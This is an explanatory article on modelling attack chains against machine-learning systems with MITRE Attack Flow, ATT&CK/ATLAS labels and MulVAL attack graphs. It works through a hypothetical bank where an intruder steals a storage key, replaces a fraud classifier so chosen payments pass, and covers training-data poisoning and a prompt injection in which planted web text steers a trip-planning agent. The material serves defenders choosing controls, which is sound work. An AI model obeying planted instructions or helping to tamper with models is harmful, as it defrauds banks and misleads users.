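Putting the list in order would help a little, but the colleague mainly needs to know what each step made possible. A step has preconditions, which must be true before the attacker can take it, and effects, which are the changes it leaves behind. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Language*, the specification of MITRE's Attack Flow format, gives examples of effects: the attacker changes something (opens a port on a firewall), learns something (a password) or becomes able to run code. Let $S_0$ be the set of facts that hold when the attack starts. Steps $a_1, \dots, a_n$ form a chain if earlier effects, together with $S_0$, supply the preconditions of every step:

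$$\mathrm{pre}(a_i) \subseteq S_0 \cup \mathrm{eff}(a_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{eff}(a_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every } i$$

To replace the bank's model, for instance, the attacker needs write access to the place where the bank stores it, and finding the storage key provides that access. The formula assumes that an attacker never loses what an earlier step gained. But somebody may cancel the key between two steps, so a careful analyst lists "the key still works" as a precondition of every step that uses it.

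The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* of Attack Flow opens with a 2015 remark by the security researcher John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Lists are good enough for some jobs, such as checking whether the bank has a detection rule for each technique. They are not enough for choosing which step to block, because that depends on what the other steps need.

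### The Attack Flow format

Attack Flow comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a part of MITRE that does research with companies. It is both a diagram of boxes and arrows and a data format. The format extends STIX 2.1, a standard for exchanging threat reports, so a program can read the same file that a person views as a diagram.

A flow consists mostly of actions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction* defines an action as one use of a technique by the attacker. A condition describes the state of the world after an action, and it can have a true branch and a false branch. In one of the Center's examples, an attacker who fails to get a password by phishing tries to guess passwords for valid accounts instead. Operators join separate branches. The attack continues past an OR if any incoming branch succeeds, and past an AND only if all of them do. Assets are the things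 that actions change or depend on, such as a password hash that one action discloses and a later one cracks.

An arrow from one action to another means that the second cannot happen until the first has succeeded, not merely that it came later. Analysts can test an arrow by asking whether the attacker could have taken the second step if the first had failed. In the ATLAS record of ShadowRay, the link from model replacement to the financial harm of mining would fail this test. Analysts may also point two arrows at one box without an operator. The Center warns that this doesn't show whether the attacker needed both branches, but accepts it when the evidence doesn't show that either.

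Each file has a scope, such as "incident", "campaign" or "attack-tree", and the analyst can give any object a confidence value from 0 to 100. In the specification, 0 means speculation, including what-if scenarios, 50 means even odds and 100 means certainty. The value measures how sure the analyst is that the record is correct, so a 70 on a phishing action doesn't mean that the phishing has a 70% chance of working. This scale would have helped with ShadowRay, where an analyst could have given the mining a value around 90 and the replacement of models a very low one.

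Cunningham and Robbins (2026) announced version 4 of *Attack Flow* on 30 July 2026. Eight organisations helped develop it, including Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group. The drawing tool now offers techniques from ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. It also offers techniques from two other MITRE catalogues, D3FEND, which covers defensive measures, and the Fight Fraud Framework, which covers what fraudsters do. Users choose which catalogues to enable, and the tool warns them when a flow contains a technique from one they left out.

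Analysts could already mix catalogues before version 4. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* guide allows techniques from ATLAS or a company's private list, and the analyst gives the action a plain name if no catalogue has a suitable entry. Version 4 mainly saves people from looking up ATLAS entries and typing them in by hand.

### A bank's fraud classifier, step by step

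A hypothetical bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to label every card payment "legitimate" or "fraudulent". The bank keeps the model file in a cloud bucket, a named storage area that programs reach over the internet. Whenever the serving endpoint restarts, it loads the file from the bucket without checking whether the contents have changed. An intruder wants the classifier to pass a chosen set of fraudulent payments and treat all other payments as before.

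| Step | Technique and release | What must be true first | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phish a data scientist | Phishing (T1566), ATT&CK v20 | The message arrives and the data scientist falls for it | The attacker has the data scientist's login |
| 2. Open the data scientist's notebook | Valid Accounts (T1078), ATT&CK v20 | The login works from outside the bank | The attacker can read the notebook |
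| 3. Find a storage key in the notebook | Unsecured Credentials: Credentials In Files (T1552.001), ATT&CK v18 | The notebook contains the key in readable form | The attacker has a key |
| 4. Second route: find a leaked key on a public website | Search Open Websites/Domains (T1593), ATT&CK v20 | An employee has published the key by mistake | The attacker has a key |
| 5. Log in to the bucket | Valid Accounts (T1078), ATT&CK v20 | Step 3 or step 4 succeeded; the key still works and allows reading and writing | The attacker can read and overwrite the model file |
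| 6. Copy the model | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530), ATT&CK v18 | The attacker can read the file | The attacker has a private copy |
| 7. Alter the copy offline | Adversarial AI Attacks (AML.T0017.000), ATLAS 5.1.0 | The attacker has the copy, sample payments and some skill in machine learning | The attacker has a model that passes the chosen payments |
| 8. Replace the file in the bucket | Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001), ATT&CK v18; Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), ATLAS 5.1.0 | The altered model is ready and the key still works | The bucket holds the altered model |
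| 9. Make the fraudulent payments | Financial Theft (T1657), ATT&CK v18 | The endpoint has loaded the altered model; the attacker has stolen card details | The attacker has the money |

Technique numbers rarely change, but a bank should look up the entries marked v18 and 5.1.0 in the current releases before adopting the table.

The flow has two starting points, steps 1 and 4, and an OR operator joins their branches before step 5. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices* recommends this when there are several possible ways in. If nobody knows how the attacker got in, it recommends starting with a condition that states this. A real investigation of this bank might well start that way, with a storage log showing that somebody used the key but no evidence of where they got it.

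Two AND operators come later, one before step 8 and one before step 9. Step 8 needs both the altered model and a working key. Step 9 also needs cards to charge, because the attacker can't make money from the altered model without them. The condition "the endpoint has loaded the altered file" sits between those two steps, and the attacker waits there for a restart. If the bank's team releases a new version first and overwrites the file, the flow takes the false branch, and the attacker has to try again or give up.

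The whole flow reduces to one logical expression. Let $s_i$ mean that step $i$ succeeds, $d$ that the endpoint loads the altered file, and $c$ that the attacker has usable cards. The fraud $F$ succeeds when

$$F = \big((s_1 \land s_2 \land s_3) \lor s_4\big) \land s_5 \land s_6 \land s_7 \land s_8 \land d \land c \land s_9$$

Training staff to recognise phishing makes $s_1$ less likely but doesn't affect the leaked key. Removing the key's write permission makes $s_8$ false, so the attack fails whichever route the intruder used. The list of techniques doesn't show this difference. How much each measure reduces the risk depends on the probabilities of the steps, and working with those probabilities requires a different method.

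The two routes may also depend on the same key. If the data scientist pasted the notebook's key into a public repository, steps 3 and 4 both lead to that key, and the bank can close both routes by cancelling it. If the steps lead to different keys, cancelling one key leaves the other route open. An analyst can show which case applies by linking both steps to one asset in the diagram, or each step to a separate asset.

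The attack crosses from the infrastructure to the model at step 5, where the intruder gains write access to the model file. The step's ATT&CK label, Valid Accounts, does not show this, because an analyst would give the same label to a login to a storage bucket unrelated to the model. A condition after step 5, "the attacker can overwrite the file that the endpoint loads", makes the crossing visible.

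One of the official example flows from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense covers the first half of such a chain. It describes a break-in at Tesla, where a vulnerable control panel for the company's computing cluster led to cryptocurrency mining and exposed credentials for Amazon storage. The Center's *Translation to OWL/RDF* uses this flow as sample data.

The flow has an arrow from step 6 to step 7 because this intruder edits a copy of the bank's own model. Another intruder might train a substitute from scratch on payment data bought elsewhere, and would then need only write access. To cover both intruders, an analyst should add a branch and an OR to the flow.

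IBM's testers carried out steps much like 5, 6 and 8 for their clients, but the bank's story as a whole is invented, so its confidence value is 0.

### Two labels for one step

Step 8 has two labels because replacing the file changes both stored data and a model. The bank can find different advice through each label.

In ATT&CK, MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) defines Stored Data Manipulation as inserting, deleting or altering data at rest to influence outcomes or hide activity. The entry includes a useful precedent for a bank, in which APT38, a North Korean group, created, deleted and altered records in databases used for transactions on SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions.

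MITRE lists three mitigations in the entry, and they vary in how well they fit the example:

- Restricting permissions on files and directories (M1022) fits best. If only the release pipeline can write to the model's folder, the data scientist's key is no use for step 8.
- Keeping backups on a separate system (M1029) doesn't prevent the replacement, but gives the bank a clean file to restore and to compare with the suspect one.
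- Encrypting sensitive information (M1041) probably does little here. A cloud service normally decrypts a file for anyone whose credentials allow access, and this attacker has such credentials.

The entry also has a detection strategy, DET0193, with three sets of rules for detecting unexpected programs that modify databases, logs, office documents and mail archives. None would detect step 8 as written, because the attacker replaces the file through the storage service and runs no program on a bank computer. The entry lists only Linux, Windows and macOS as platforms, so an analyst who filters the matrix for cloud techniques could miss the label. The bank should apply the same principle to the storage service by checking whether any account other than the release pipeline writes to that folder.

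A separate MITRE collection partly fills the gap. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1565.001 Stored Data Manipulation* page maps security controls for cloud services, including encryption and limits on the use of production data, to this technique. It describes encryption as preventing unauthorised access or tampering, which is too optimistic if an intruder has stolen the key.

ATLAS treats the same act as manipulation of an AI model, and its tactics give a better idea of what comes next. ATT&CK files Stored Data Manipulation under Impact, normally the last stage of an attack. ATLAS 5.1.0 mentions manipulated models under Persistence, as something attackers leave behind to keep their foothold, and poisoning the target model under AI Attack Staging, as preparation. A bank that finds the altered file and thinks in terms of the ATLAS tactics is more likely to realize that the attacker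 hasn't yet made the payments and that it may still have time to stop them. If it thinks in terms of Impact, it may conclude that the damage is already done.

The ATLAS label should also prompt someone to run the old and new files on the same payments and compare the scores, which nobody would do for an ordinary document. The label helps less with detection. MITRE counts 26 mitigations and no detection strategies in its notes for ATLAS data version 5.0.0, while its notes for ATT&CK version 20 count 703 detection strategies in the Enterprise matrix alone.

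One workable rule is to label each step by the effect that the next step uses, and to add a second label only if it would prompt a different check. Step 8 needs the ATLAS label because step 9 uses the model's changed output. It also needs the ATT&CK label, which comes with advice on the other work required, finding out who wrote to the bucket and restoring the file. Step 1 needs only one label. ATLAS has its own versions of many ATT&CK techniques, but a second label for ordinary phishing would not lead anyone at the bank to do anything new.

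Each step needs a description of its effect as well as its labels. IBM's testers also overwrote model files, but they did so to take over the serving machine and left the predictions alone. An analyst might still give that step the same pair of labels, so the condition after it should specify whether the attacker took over the machine or changed the predictions.

The data format makes double labelling slightly awkward. In the specification from before version 4, an action has one field for a technique number. It is better to draw one box, put one number in the field and write the other in the description or in a tag, a reusable marker that version 4 lets users attach to any object. If the analyst drew a separate box for each label, an arrow between them would falsely mean that one act enabled the other, and a program that counts actions would count the replacement twice.

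For now the ATT&CK number is the more practical choice for the main field. According to Cunningham and Robbins, the software attaches ATT&CK's mitigations and detection strategies to a flow and recommends others from the same catalogue. They mention no such support for ATLAS, although the software now offers ATLAS techniques.

### Labels that change between releases

A flow may stay in use for years while the catalogues keep changing. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that ATT&CK has a new major version twice a year. In April 2026, for example, ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding from defenders, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking the tools defenders rely on.

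MITRE had good reasons for the split. Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*, an Italian preview of the release, explains that the old tactic had grown to more than 40 techniques with no common aim. Defenders have to find an intruder who blends in by looking for unusual behaviour in the data their security tools collect, but they lose that data when an intruder switches the tools off. In the bank's case, logging in with a real key is Stealth, whereas turning off the bucket's access log would be Defense Impairment. Before April, an analyst would have filed both under Defense Evasion.

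The numbering makes the change easy to miss. As SCYTHE points out, Stealth has kept the old tactic's number, TA0005, and Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112. A program that looks up TA0005 in an old flow will find a valid entry and raise no error, but the entry now covers only part of what the analyst meant. The same applies to ATLAS 5.1.0, where Defense Evasion refers to TA0005 in ATT&CK and so now links to Stealth. This happens to be tolerable because the ATLAS text describes evading AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors, which mostly involves hiding.

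Labels change in other ways too. Stored Data Manipulation used to have the number T1492, and a copy of ATT&CK kept by the security company Glexia links the old entry to T1565.001. A search for the new number would miss flows written before the change. In ATLAS, AML.T0000 kept its number but got a new name. It was "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials" in an older list published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and is "Search Open Technical Databases" in ATLAS version 5.1.0.

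Old flows are still useful if the analyst wrote the release beside each label, as in the table above. MITRE's *Version History* links to preserved copies of earlier ATT&CK sites, so a reader can look up what a label meant at the time. The major version number is usually enough, since minor releases mostly correct typos and data. When a team reuses an old flow, it should add the current label and keep the original beside it. If the team overwrites the original, readers can't tell whether the analyst in 2025 meant hiding or sabotage.

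The preconditions and effects keep their meaning much longer. For example, "the attacker can overwrite the file that the endpoint loads" will mean the same thing after any number of releases.

### Suggested steps and missing branches

Version 4 includes two features that speed up drawing a flow. One uses AI to draft the flow from a report, web page or plain text. The other is the Technique Inference Engine, a machine-learning model that suggests techniques likely to occur with those already in the flow. MITRE trained it on threat reports and detection data.

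This training is a serious limitation for combined chains. The engine suggests ATT&CK techniques, and it learned from reports of what investigators have seen. Because altered models rarely appear in incident records, the engine is unlikely to suggest altering one after somebody logs in to a storage bucket. It will presumably suggest whatever intruders have usually done with cloud keys. An analyst who accepts the suggestions may end up with a plausible flow for a routine theft that has no box for the attack the bank most needs to consider.

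Accepting the engine's suggestions can also add false dependencies to a flow. The engine estimates which techniques occur together, but the tool can insert an accepted suggestion directly as a connected action, and a connection in a flow means that the later step depends on the earlier one. Phishing and cryptocurrency mining may appear in many of the same reports without one requiring the other. Cunningham and Robbins do tell teams to check the results against the source and correct wrong assumptions. The test for arrows can help with that check, because it removes the arrow if the suggested step could have happened without the step before it.

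Drafts that AI generates from reports carry a similar risk. Much of the published material on attacks against models mixes what happened with what an attacker "could" do next, as in the accounts of ShadowRay and of the open container registries, and a draft may turn both into identical boxes. The Center recommends choosing first-hand technical analyses that separate facts from assumptions, and warns against reports that are mainly about a security product. This advice helps to some extent, but few reports on combined chains would fully meet that standard, so the analyst has to lower the confidence value of every step in the draft that nobody observed.

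A different weakness comes from the format itself. Each file contains one flow, which can branch through operators but includes only the branches that somebody thought of. The bank's flow has two ways to get a key and one way to change the classifier. It leaves out an intruder who edits the training code, adds mislabelled payments to the training data, or changes the registry so that the endpoint loads a different file. A reader can't tell from the diagram whether the analyst ruled these out or forgot them. A colleague can help by adding branches, but may miss the same ones. To find every route that the bank's permissions allow, somebody has to compute the routes from a description of the system.

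### A shared record for two teams

The best argument for drawing flows anyway is that nobody at most companies knows the whole chain. The bank's security staff know that keys leak and can see who used one, but they may not know that one file among thousands in the bucket decides which payments go through. The people who run the classifier know this, and they also know when the endpoint restarts, but they probably don't follow reports of stolen cloud credentials. If each group keeps its own list, the security staff's list ends with a login to a storage bucket, and the classifier team's list begins with a model that has gone wrong for no apparent reason.

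To draw a flow, the two groups have to agree on the boxes in between. They can't draw step 8 without establishing who may write to the folder. The condition after it depends on whether the endpoint loads whatever file it finds, which only the model's operators can answer. If they say it first checks the file against an approved copy, a leaked key is less dangerous than the security staff feared. If they don't know, the bank can investigate before an attack happens.

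Version 4 has tags that can show whether the bank would detect a step, which fixes are incomplete and what protection is already in place. It can also display the same flow as a full diagram for investigators or in a compact layout for a briefing. The bank's fraud department can help model the last step, since the Fight Fraud Framework gives it terms for describing how criminals turn accepted payments into money.

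The Center's overview claims that flows help attack and defense teams communicate precisely and help managers decide where to spend money, but it offers no measurements to support this. Three large banks helped to develop version 4, which suggests that they expect to use it, but a comparison between teams that draw flows and teams that keep lists would be much better evidence. The benefit also depends on security staff and machine-learning staff drawing the flow together. If security staff draw it alone, the steps that involve the model will probably be vague.

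A finished flow that covers a company's own systems is also sensitive, because it shows which key opens which folder. Cunningham and Robbins describe markings that restrict who may receive a flow and remain on exported pictures. Companies that don't want to send their reports to an outside service can run the AI drafting feature on their own machines.

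## Computing possible chains and their likelihood with attack graphs

A defender can find attack routes that nobody thought to draw in a flow by computing an attack graph, which maps every sequence of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal in a given system. The defender describes the system and the general ways attackers gain access, and a program works out the routes. If the defender also supplies chances of success, the program can estimate how likely an attacker is to reach the goal and how much each control would reduce that likelihood.

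### Facts, rules and derivations

Many researchers have built on MulVAL, an open-source program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel introduced in *MulVAL* (2005). Its input consists of facts and rules written in a simple logic language called Datalog. The facts record which programs run on each machine, which flaws a scanner found in them, and which machines the firewall allows to communicate. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, the attacker gains this". Under one of the original rules, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a flaw that outsiders can exploit, the program listens on a network port, and the attacker can reach that port. The rule doesn't name a particular flaw, so when someone discovers a new one, the defender only has to add a fact.

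MulVAL applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results to its list of facts, and repeats until it finds nothing new. It then compares what the attacker could access with a policy that lists who may access what. The facts and rules behind each result make up the graph. A rule needs all of its conditions, like an AND in an attack flow, while a derived fact, such as "the attacker can run code on the file server", needs only one successful rule, like an OR.

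Two rules are enough to connect the layers in the bank example, where the artifact store is the cloud bucket that holds the fraud classifier:

- **Infrastructure rule:** an attacker can write to the artifact store if they hold a storage key and the key allows writing there.
- **ML rule:** an attacker can change the classifier's answers if they can write to the artifact store, the serving endpoint loads the altered file, and the altered model passes the bank's validation tests.

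The result of the first rule is a condition of the second, so the program joins the two rules at write access to the store, which is the crossing step. The bank's security staff could write the first rule and the people who run the classifier could write the second, without either group knowing the whole chain. If somebody later records that an old backup job also has a key with write permission, the program will find the route from that key to the classifier, even if nobody was looking for it.

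Ou and colleagues simulated an attack that linked steps across several machines. The attacker took over a web server and used it to reach a file server from which workstations loaded their programs. The attacker then altered those programs and gained access to confidential project files when an employee ran one.

They also ran MulVAL on a real network with seven hundred users. A scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but only one would have let an outsider reach protected files. The administrators fixed that one and could leave the other three, which only somebody already on the machine could exploit. This let them avoid restarting computers that had been running for months. The reasoning took less than 16 seconds for a simulated network of 2,000 machines. MulVAL can also add hypothetical flaws to test how secure a network would remain if new flaws were discovered. Checking every pair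 of such flaws in twenty programs on 1,000 machines took 273 seconds.

MulVAL is fast because it assumes, like the earlier formula for a chain of steps, that an attacker never loses what they have gained. It therefore records only what the attacker can gain and ignores most of the possible orders of events. The same assumption means it can't represent a revoked key or an overwritten model.

The original rules would also miss some effects of an attack on a model file. Under one rule, an attacker who can alter a user's files can gain that user's permissions, because the user may run an altered program. Applied to a model file, this rule predicts that the attacker can take over the machine that loads it, as IBM's testers did, but not that the attacker can change fraud scores. Ou and colleagues also had no rules for flaws that cause only a loss of integrity, because their vulnerability database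 did not specify what information an attacker could modify.

### Adding machine-learning systems to the graph

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021; final journal version 2023), Bitton, Maman and colleagues extended MulVAL to cover machine-learning models. They argued that existing tools treat all files alike, even though someone who alters a training file can influence decisions far beyond the machine that stores it.

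They took the systems that Uber and Google use to build models as their reference and listed fifteen assets. Some are places where data or models sit, such as the feature store, which holds data prepared for training, and the model repository. Others are processes, such as labelling, training, validation and performance monitoring. They also listed eight threats, which fall roughly under three goals:

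| Attacker's goal | Threats |
|---|---|
| Tampering | A wrong answer to a chosen input; deployment of a corrupted model |
| Disclosure | Whether a record was in the training data; general properties of the data; the data themselves; the model itself |
| Denial of service | So many wrong answers that the model is useless; inputs that take very long to process |

The added facts record which algorithm and training data produced each model, which machines hold them, and which jobs convert the data from one form to another. The added rules define what ordinary access lets an attacker learn about a model or do to it. For example, an attacker who can read a model's file gains full knowledge of the model (a crossing by reading). Another rule gives everyone the same knowledge if the model is public, as it was in Microsoft's second exercise.

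The rule for one kind of poisoning has more conditions. The attacker must be able to write to the training data and its labels, know what task the model performs, and have similar data to prepare the poisoned examples with. The system must retrain the model continuously, and the attacker must be able to send inputs to the trained model. If the company never retrains the model, the poisoned examples don't affect it, and the program derives no attack.

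Bitton and colleagues describe 21 attack techniques from the research literature, but none involves replacing a finished model file. All the poisoning techniques work through the training data. To include the bank's chain or the replacements in IBM's scenarios in the graph, a defender would probably have to add a rule like the ML rule above.

To rank the techniques by severity, Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning to compare attributes of attacks in pairs. For example, the experts judged which of two kinds of access was harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues consider strong. The experts rated access to the deployed model's file as the hardest to obtain. Attacks that need only the model's answers ranked as the most severe. Poisoning scored relatively low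 because the attacker must be able to write to the training set.

That last result doesn't apply to an intruder who already has write access. The experts rated poisoning as difficult because of the access it requires, but in a combined chain, earlier steps have already supplied that access. Multiplying the probability of those steps by the full severity score would count the same difficulty twice. Bitton and colleagues mostly avoid this by using only the expert ratings for how well an attack performs and how much harm it does in their path calculations.

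Their demonstration concerns an invented company with a website, a prediction service that customers can query, and an internal feature store. The company trains a new model every hour and puts it straight into service. To keep the graph readable, they considered only attempts to make the model misjudge a chosen input, and only two techniques. The program found two paths:

- **Path 1** involves no break-in. The attacker sends queries to the prediction service and uses the answers to find an input that fools the model.
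- **Path 2** is a combined chain. The attacker exploits a flaw in the web server, uses it to reach the feature store, exploits a second flaw there to alter the training data, and waits for the next model.

The risk of a path is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. Bitton and colleagues used 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 as the chances of success for easy, moderate and difficult steps. They took these values from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for the severity of software flaws:

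$$\text{Path 1: } 0.61 \times 0.33 \approx 0.20, \qquad \text{Path 2: } 0.71 \times 0.61 \times 0.35 \times 0.66 \approx 0.10$$

Poisoning had twice the impact (0.66 against 0.33), but the combined chain needed three successes instead of one. On these figures, the company should deal with path 1 first. The demonstration confirms that one program can analyze a web-server flaw and a poisoned model together. It doesn't test whether the probabilities are right. CVSS uses the three values as weights in a severity formula, and nobody derived them by counting successful attacks.

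Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), from two American universities and NIST, the US standards institute, also argue in *Attacks on ML Systems* that risk analysis designed for company software and networks no longer suits machine learning well. They present a "vision" of a new framework for two challenges peculiar to such systems, and describe it as an initial step. NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (2016), a project page updated in April 2026, describes later work on how one event causes another in an attack on a model. Singhal (2025) presented that work at a conference in November, in *Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. Bitton and colleagues are more useful to a defender who wants to compute something now, because they supply rules and a method of calculation.

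### Language models and agents

Most of the techniques Bitton and colleagues modelled concern classifiers and similar systems. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. Their facts record which agent receives the user's request, which agents exchange data, which language model each agent uses and which safeguards it lacks. They also built a database of attacks on particular models, with published success rates where available. Its 44 records cover 37 model versions and come from three papers and the team's own tests.

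One of ATAG's two test applications plans trips with three agents. The first chooses a city, the second researches it on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. An instruction planted in the user's request sends the second agent to a malicious website. Hidden text on the site then leads the third agent to recommend a place the attacker chose. ATAG reproduced this attack as three linked steps.

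Gandhi and colleagues treat that as validation, but they had written rules for exactly this kind of attack, so the program was almost certain to find it. Predicting an attack on an application that nobody had yet attacked would be much better evidence. Both test attacks also arrive as text, without a break-in. To model a case like McKinsey's assistant, a defender would need to add a rule that an attacker who can write to the database can change the agents' instructions. This should be possible, since MulVAL already handles break-ins to databases.

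*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) addresses the infrastructure half of the chain. It uses MulVAL to find attacks that reach victims through software they trust, as TeamPCP's attack did through Trivy.

MulVAL needs details of the system's configuration, which a company may not have while it is still designing a product. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) therefore build trees of attacks and defences from a system's design, in this case a healthcare assistant's. The trees start from three harms (unsafe medical guidance, leaked patient records and loss of service) and combine ordinary break-ins, attacks on the model and manipulated prompts. They note that an attacker who needs a model's parameters may first have to compromise the infrastructure, which is another crossing by reading. They also found that the threats often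 merged into a few main paths with shared choke points. This is a single case study, and the analysts chose how to draw the trees, so other systems may have fewer choke points.

Agents also choose their steps as they work, so a description of their permissions doesn't show what they will do. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph that combines an agent's fixed components with events recorded while it runs, including outside documents it read and results its tools returned. An auditor can use the graph to judge whether a particular path broke a security boundary, whereas MulVAL finds paths an attacker could take.

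All of these graphs depend on people who know which facts and rules to enter. According to *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), existing tools require somebody to have already supplied these facts and rules. The paper proposes extracting rules from threat reports automatically. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes using AI to generate MulVAL rules but leaves measuring their accuracy to future work. Like the Technique Inference Engine's suggestions, rules extracted from threat reports will presumably include few ways of altering a model.

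A missing rule is hard to notice because the program still produces a graph without it. Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, looked for gaps by matching all the published MulVAL rules with ATT&CK techniques. A defender of a machine-learning system would need to do the same with ATLAS. Missing facts are also hard to notice. Security scanners report flaws and open ports, but somebody will probably have to record by hand which endpoint loads which model file.

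### The probability that a chain succeeds

Suppose a step has conditions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and succeeds with probability $q$ once they all hold. A state, such as having write access to the store, may be reachable by $n$ routes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. If everything is independent, then

$$P(\text{step}) = q \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(c_j), \qquad P(\text{state}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

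The second formula works because the attacker fails to reach the state only if every route fails. For two routes, it equals $p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2$. Bitton and colleagues use this form, in which subtracting $p_1p_2$ avoids double-counting the cases where both routes succeed. The program works from the facts towards the goal, computing each probability after the ones it depends on. If two states each lead to the other, their probabilities depend on each other, so the analyst has to break the loop first.

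In the bank example, the intruder can get a storage key from a phished data scientist's notebook or find a leaked one on a public website. All the probabilities below are invented:

- Phishing succeeds with probability 0.3, and the notebook then yields a key that allows writing with probability 0.5.
- The intruder finds a suitable leaked key with probability 0.10.
- The endpoint loads the altered file with probability 0.6.
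- The altered model passes the bank's validation tests with probability 0.5.

The notebook route therefore succeeds with probability $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, and the rest follows:

$$P(\text{write access}) = 1 - (1 - 0.15)(1 - 0.10) = 0.235$$

$$P(\text{chain}) = 0.235 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.0705$$

So the intruder gets an altered model into service about 7% of the time. The calculation assumes that the intruder tries both routes and has the skill to prepare a suitable model. To find the probability of fraud, the bank would multiply this figure by the chance that the intruder has usable stolen cards.

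The result is also the probability that a single intruder succeeds, not the probability of a success within a year. If ten intruders tried in a year and their attempts were independent, at least one would succeed with probability $1 - (1 - 0.0705)^{10} \approx 0.52$. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because all the intruders would face the same validation tests, whether weak or strong.

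### Where a control has the most effect

The bank can repeat the calculation for each control it is considering. Training might halve the chance that phishing succeeds, from 0.3 to 0.15. If the endpoint instead checked each file's digital signature, which only the holder of a secret signing key can produce, the chance that it loads an altered file might fall from 0.6 to 0.05.

| Change | Write access | Altered file loaded | Whole chain |
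|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.6 | 0.0705 |
| Phishing succeeds half as often | 0.1675 | 0.6 | 0.050 |
| Phishing never succeeds | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.030 |
| Altered files load half as often | 0.235 | 0.3 | 0.035 |
| Endpoint checks signatures | 0.235 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Endpoint checks signatures, but the intruder has the signing key | 0.235 | 0.6 | 0.0705 |

Checking signatures works much better than the phishing training, partly because it is assumed to stop eleven out of every twelve altered files that would otherwise load, whereas the training is assumed to stop only half of the phishing attempts that would otherwise succeed. The check also acts on a step that both routes need, so halving the chance that the endpoint loads an altered file reduces the chain's probability by 50%. Halving the success of phishing reduces it by only 29%, because the leaked key still works. Even if phishing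 never succeeded, the remaining risk would be about five times as high as with signature checks.

A step that every route passes through is a cut point, and blocking it stops the attack. In this graph, the bank could block the attack by preventing outsiders from writing to the store, refusing to load altered files, or catching altered models in validation. If a graph has no cut point, the defender has to look for a small group of steps to block that together cover every route.

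A stolen signing key defeats the signature check, since the intruder can sign the altered model and the endpoint will accept it. The graph should therefore include the signing key as an asset with its own attack routes. TeamPCP got into Trivy with a credential from a build pipeline, where signing keys may also be kept. Let $k$ be the chance that an intruder with write access can also use the signing key. The endpoint then loads the altered file with probability $0.6k + 0.05(1-k)$. Signing therefore gives a bank very little protection if it keeps the signing key in the same notebook as the storage key. If $k$ is 0.5, the chain succeeds about 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% if the intruder can't use the key. If $k$ is above about 0.69, halving the success rate of phishing makes the chain less likely to succeed than checking signatures does.

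### Errors in the inputs

The result is less precise than it looks, because the formulas are exact but the inputs are guesses. If all five probabilities were really half as large, the chain would succeed about 0.6% of the time, and if they were all twice as large, up to a maximum of 1, it would succeed 68% of the time. Errors of a factor of two in either direction, which seem quite likely here, can therefore produce answers that differ by a factor of about a hundred. The incident records are too vague about models to narrow this range much.

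Agreement between estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate. The eight experts in the survey by Bitton and colleagues largely agreed, but they could share a mistaken view of what attackers find difficult. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports a similar check on a language model that estimated how much AI would help attackers. Its estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The model's designers concluded that it was internally consistent, which doesn't establish that it was accurate. Its estimates of expected harm also differed from those of human experts.

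Treating the two routes as independent is also an assumption, and it fails if both lead to the same key. In the extreme case, the leaked key works only when the notebook route would have worked anyway. Write access then has the probability of the likelier route, 0.15, and the chain's probability falls to 0.045. ATAG always takes the highest value where routes join, so it would give 0.045 even if the routes were independent. At the other extreme, the two routes never succeed together, and the chain's probability rises to 0.075. The independence assumption therefore doesn't matter a great deal for this part of the graph.

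Dependence matters more for steps that must all succeed. The last two steps have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which give 0.30 if they are independent. But a bank that lets its endpoint load any file it finds may also be careless about validation. If the two weaknesses occur together as often as these figures allow, their joint probability is 0.5 and the chain's probability rises to about 0.118. If they occur together as rarely as possible, the joint probability is 0.1 and the chain's probability falls to about 0.024. When weaknesses have a common cause, multiplying therefore tends to underestimate a chain's probability, while the formula for alternative routes tends to overestimate the probability that at least one route succeeds.

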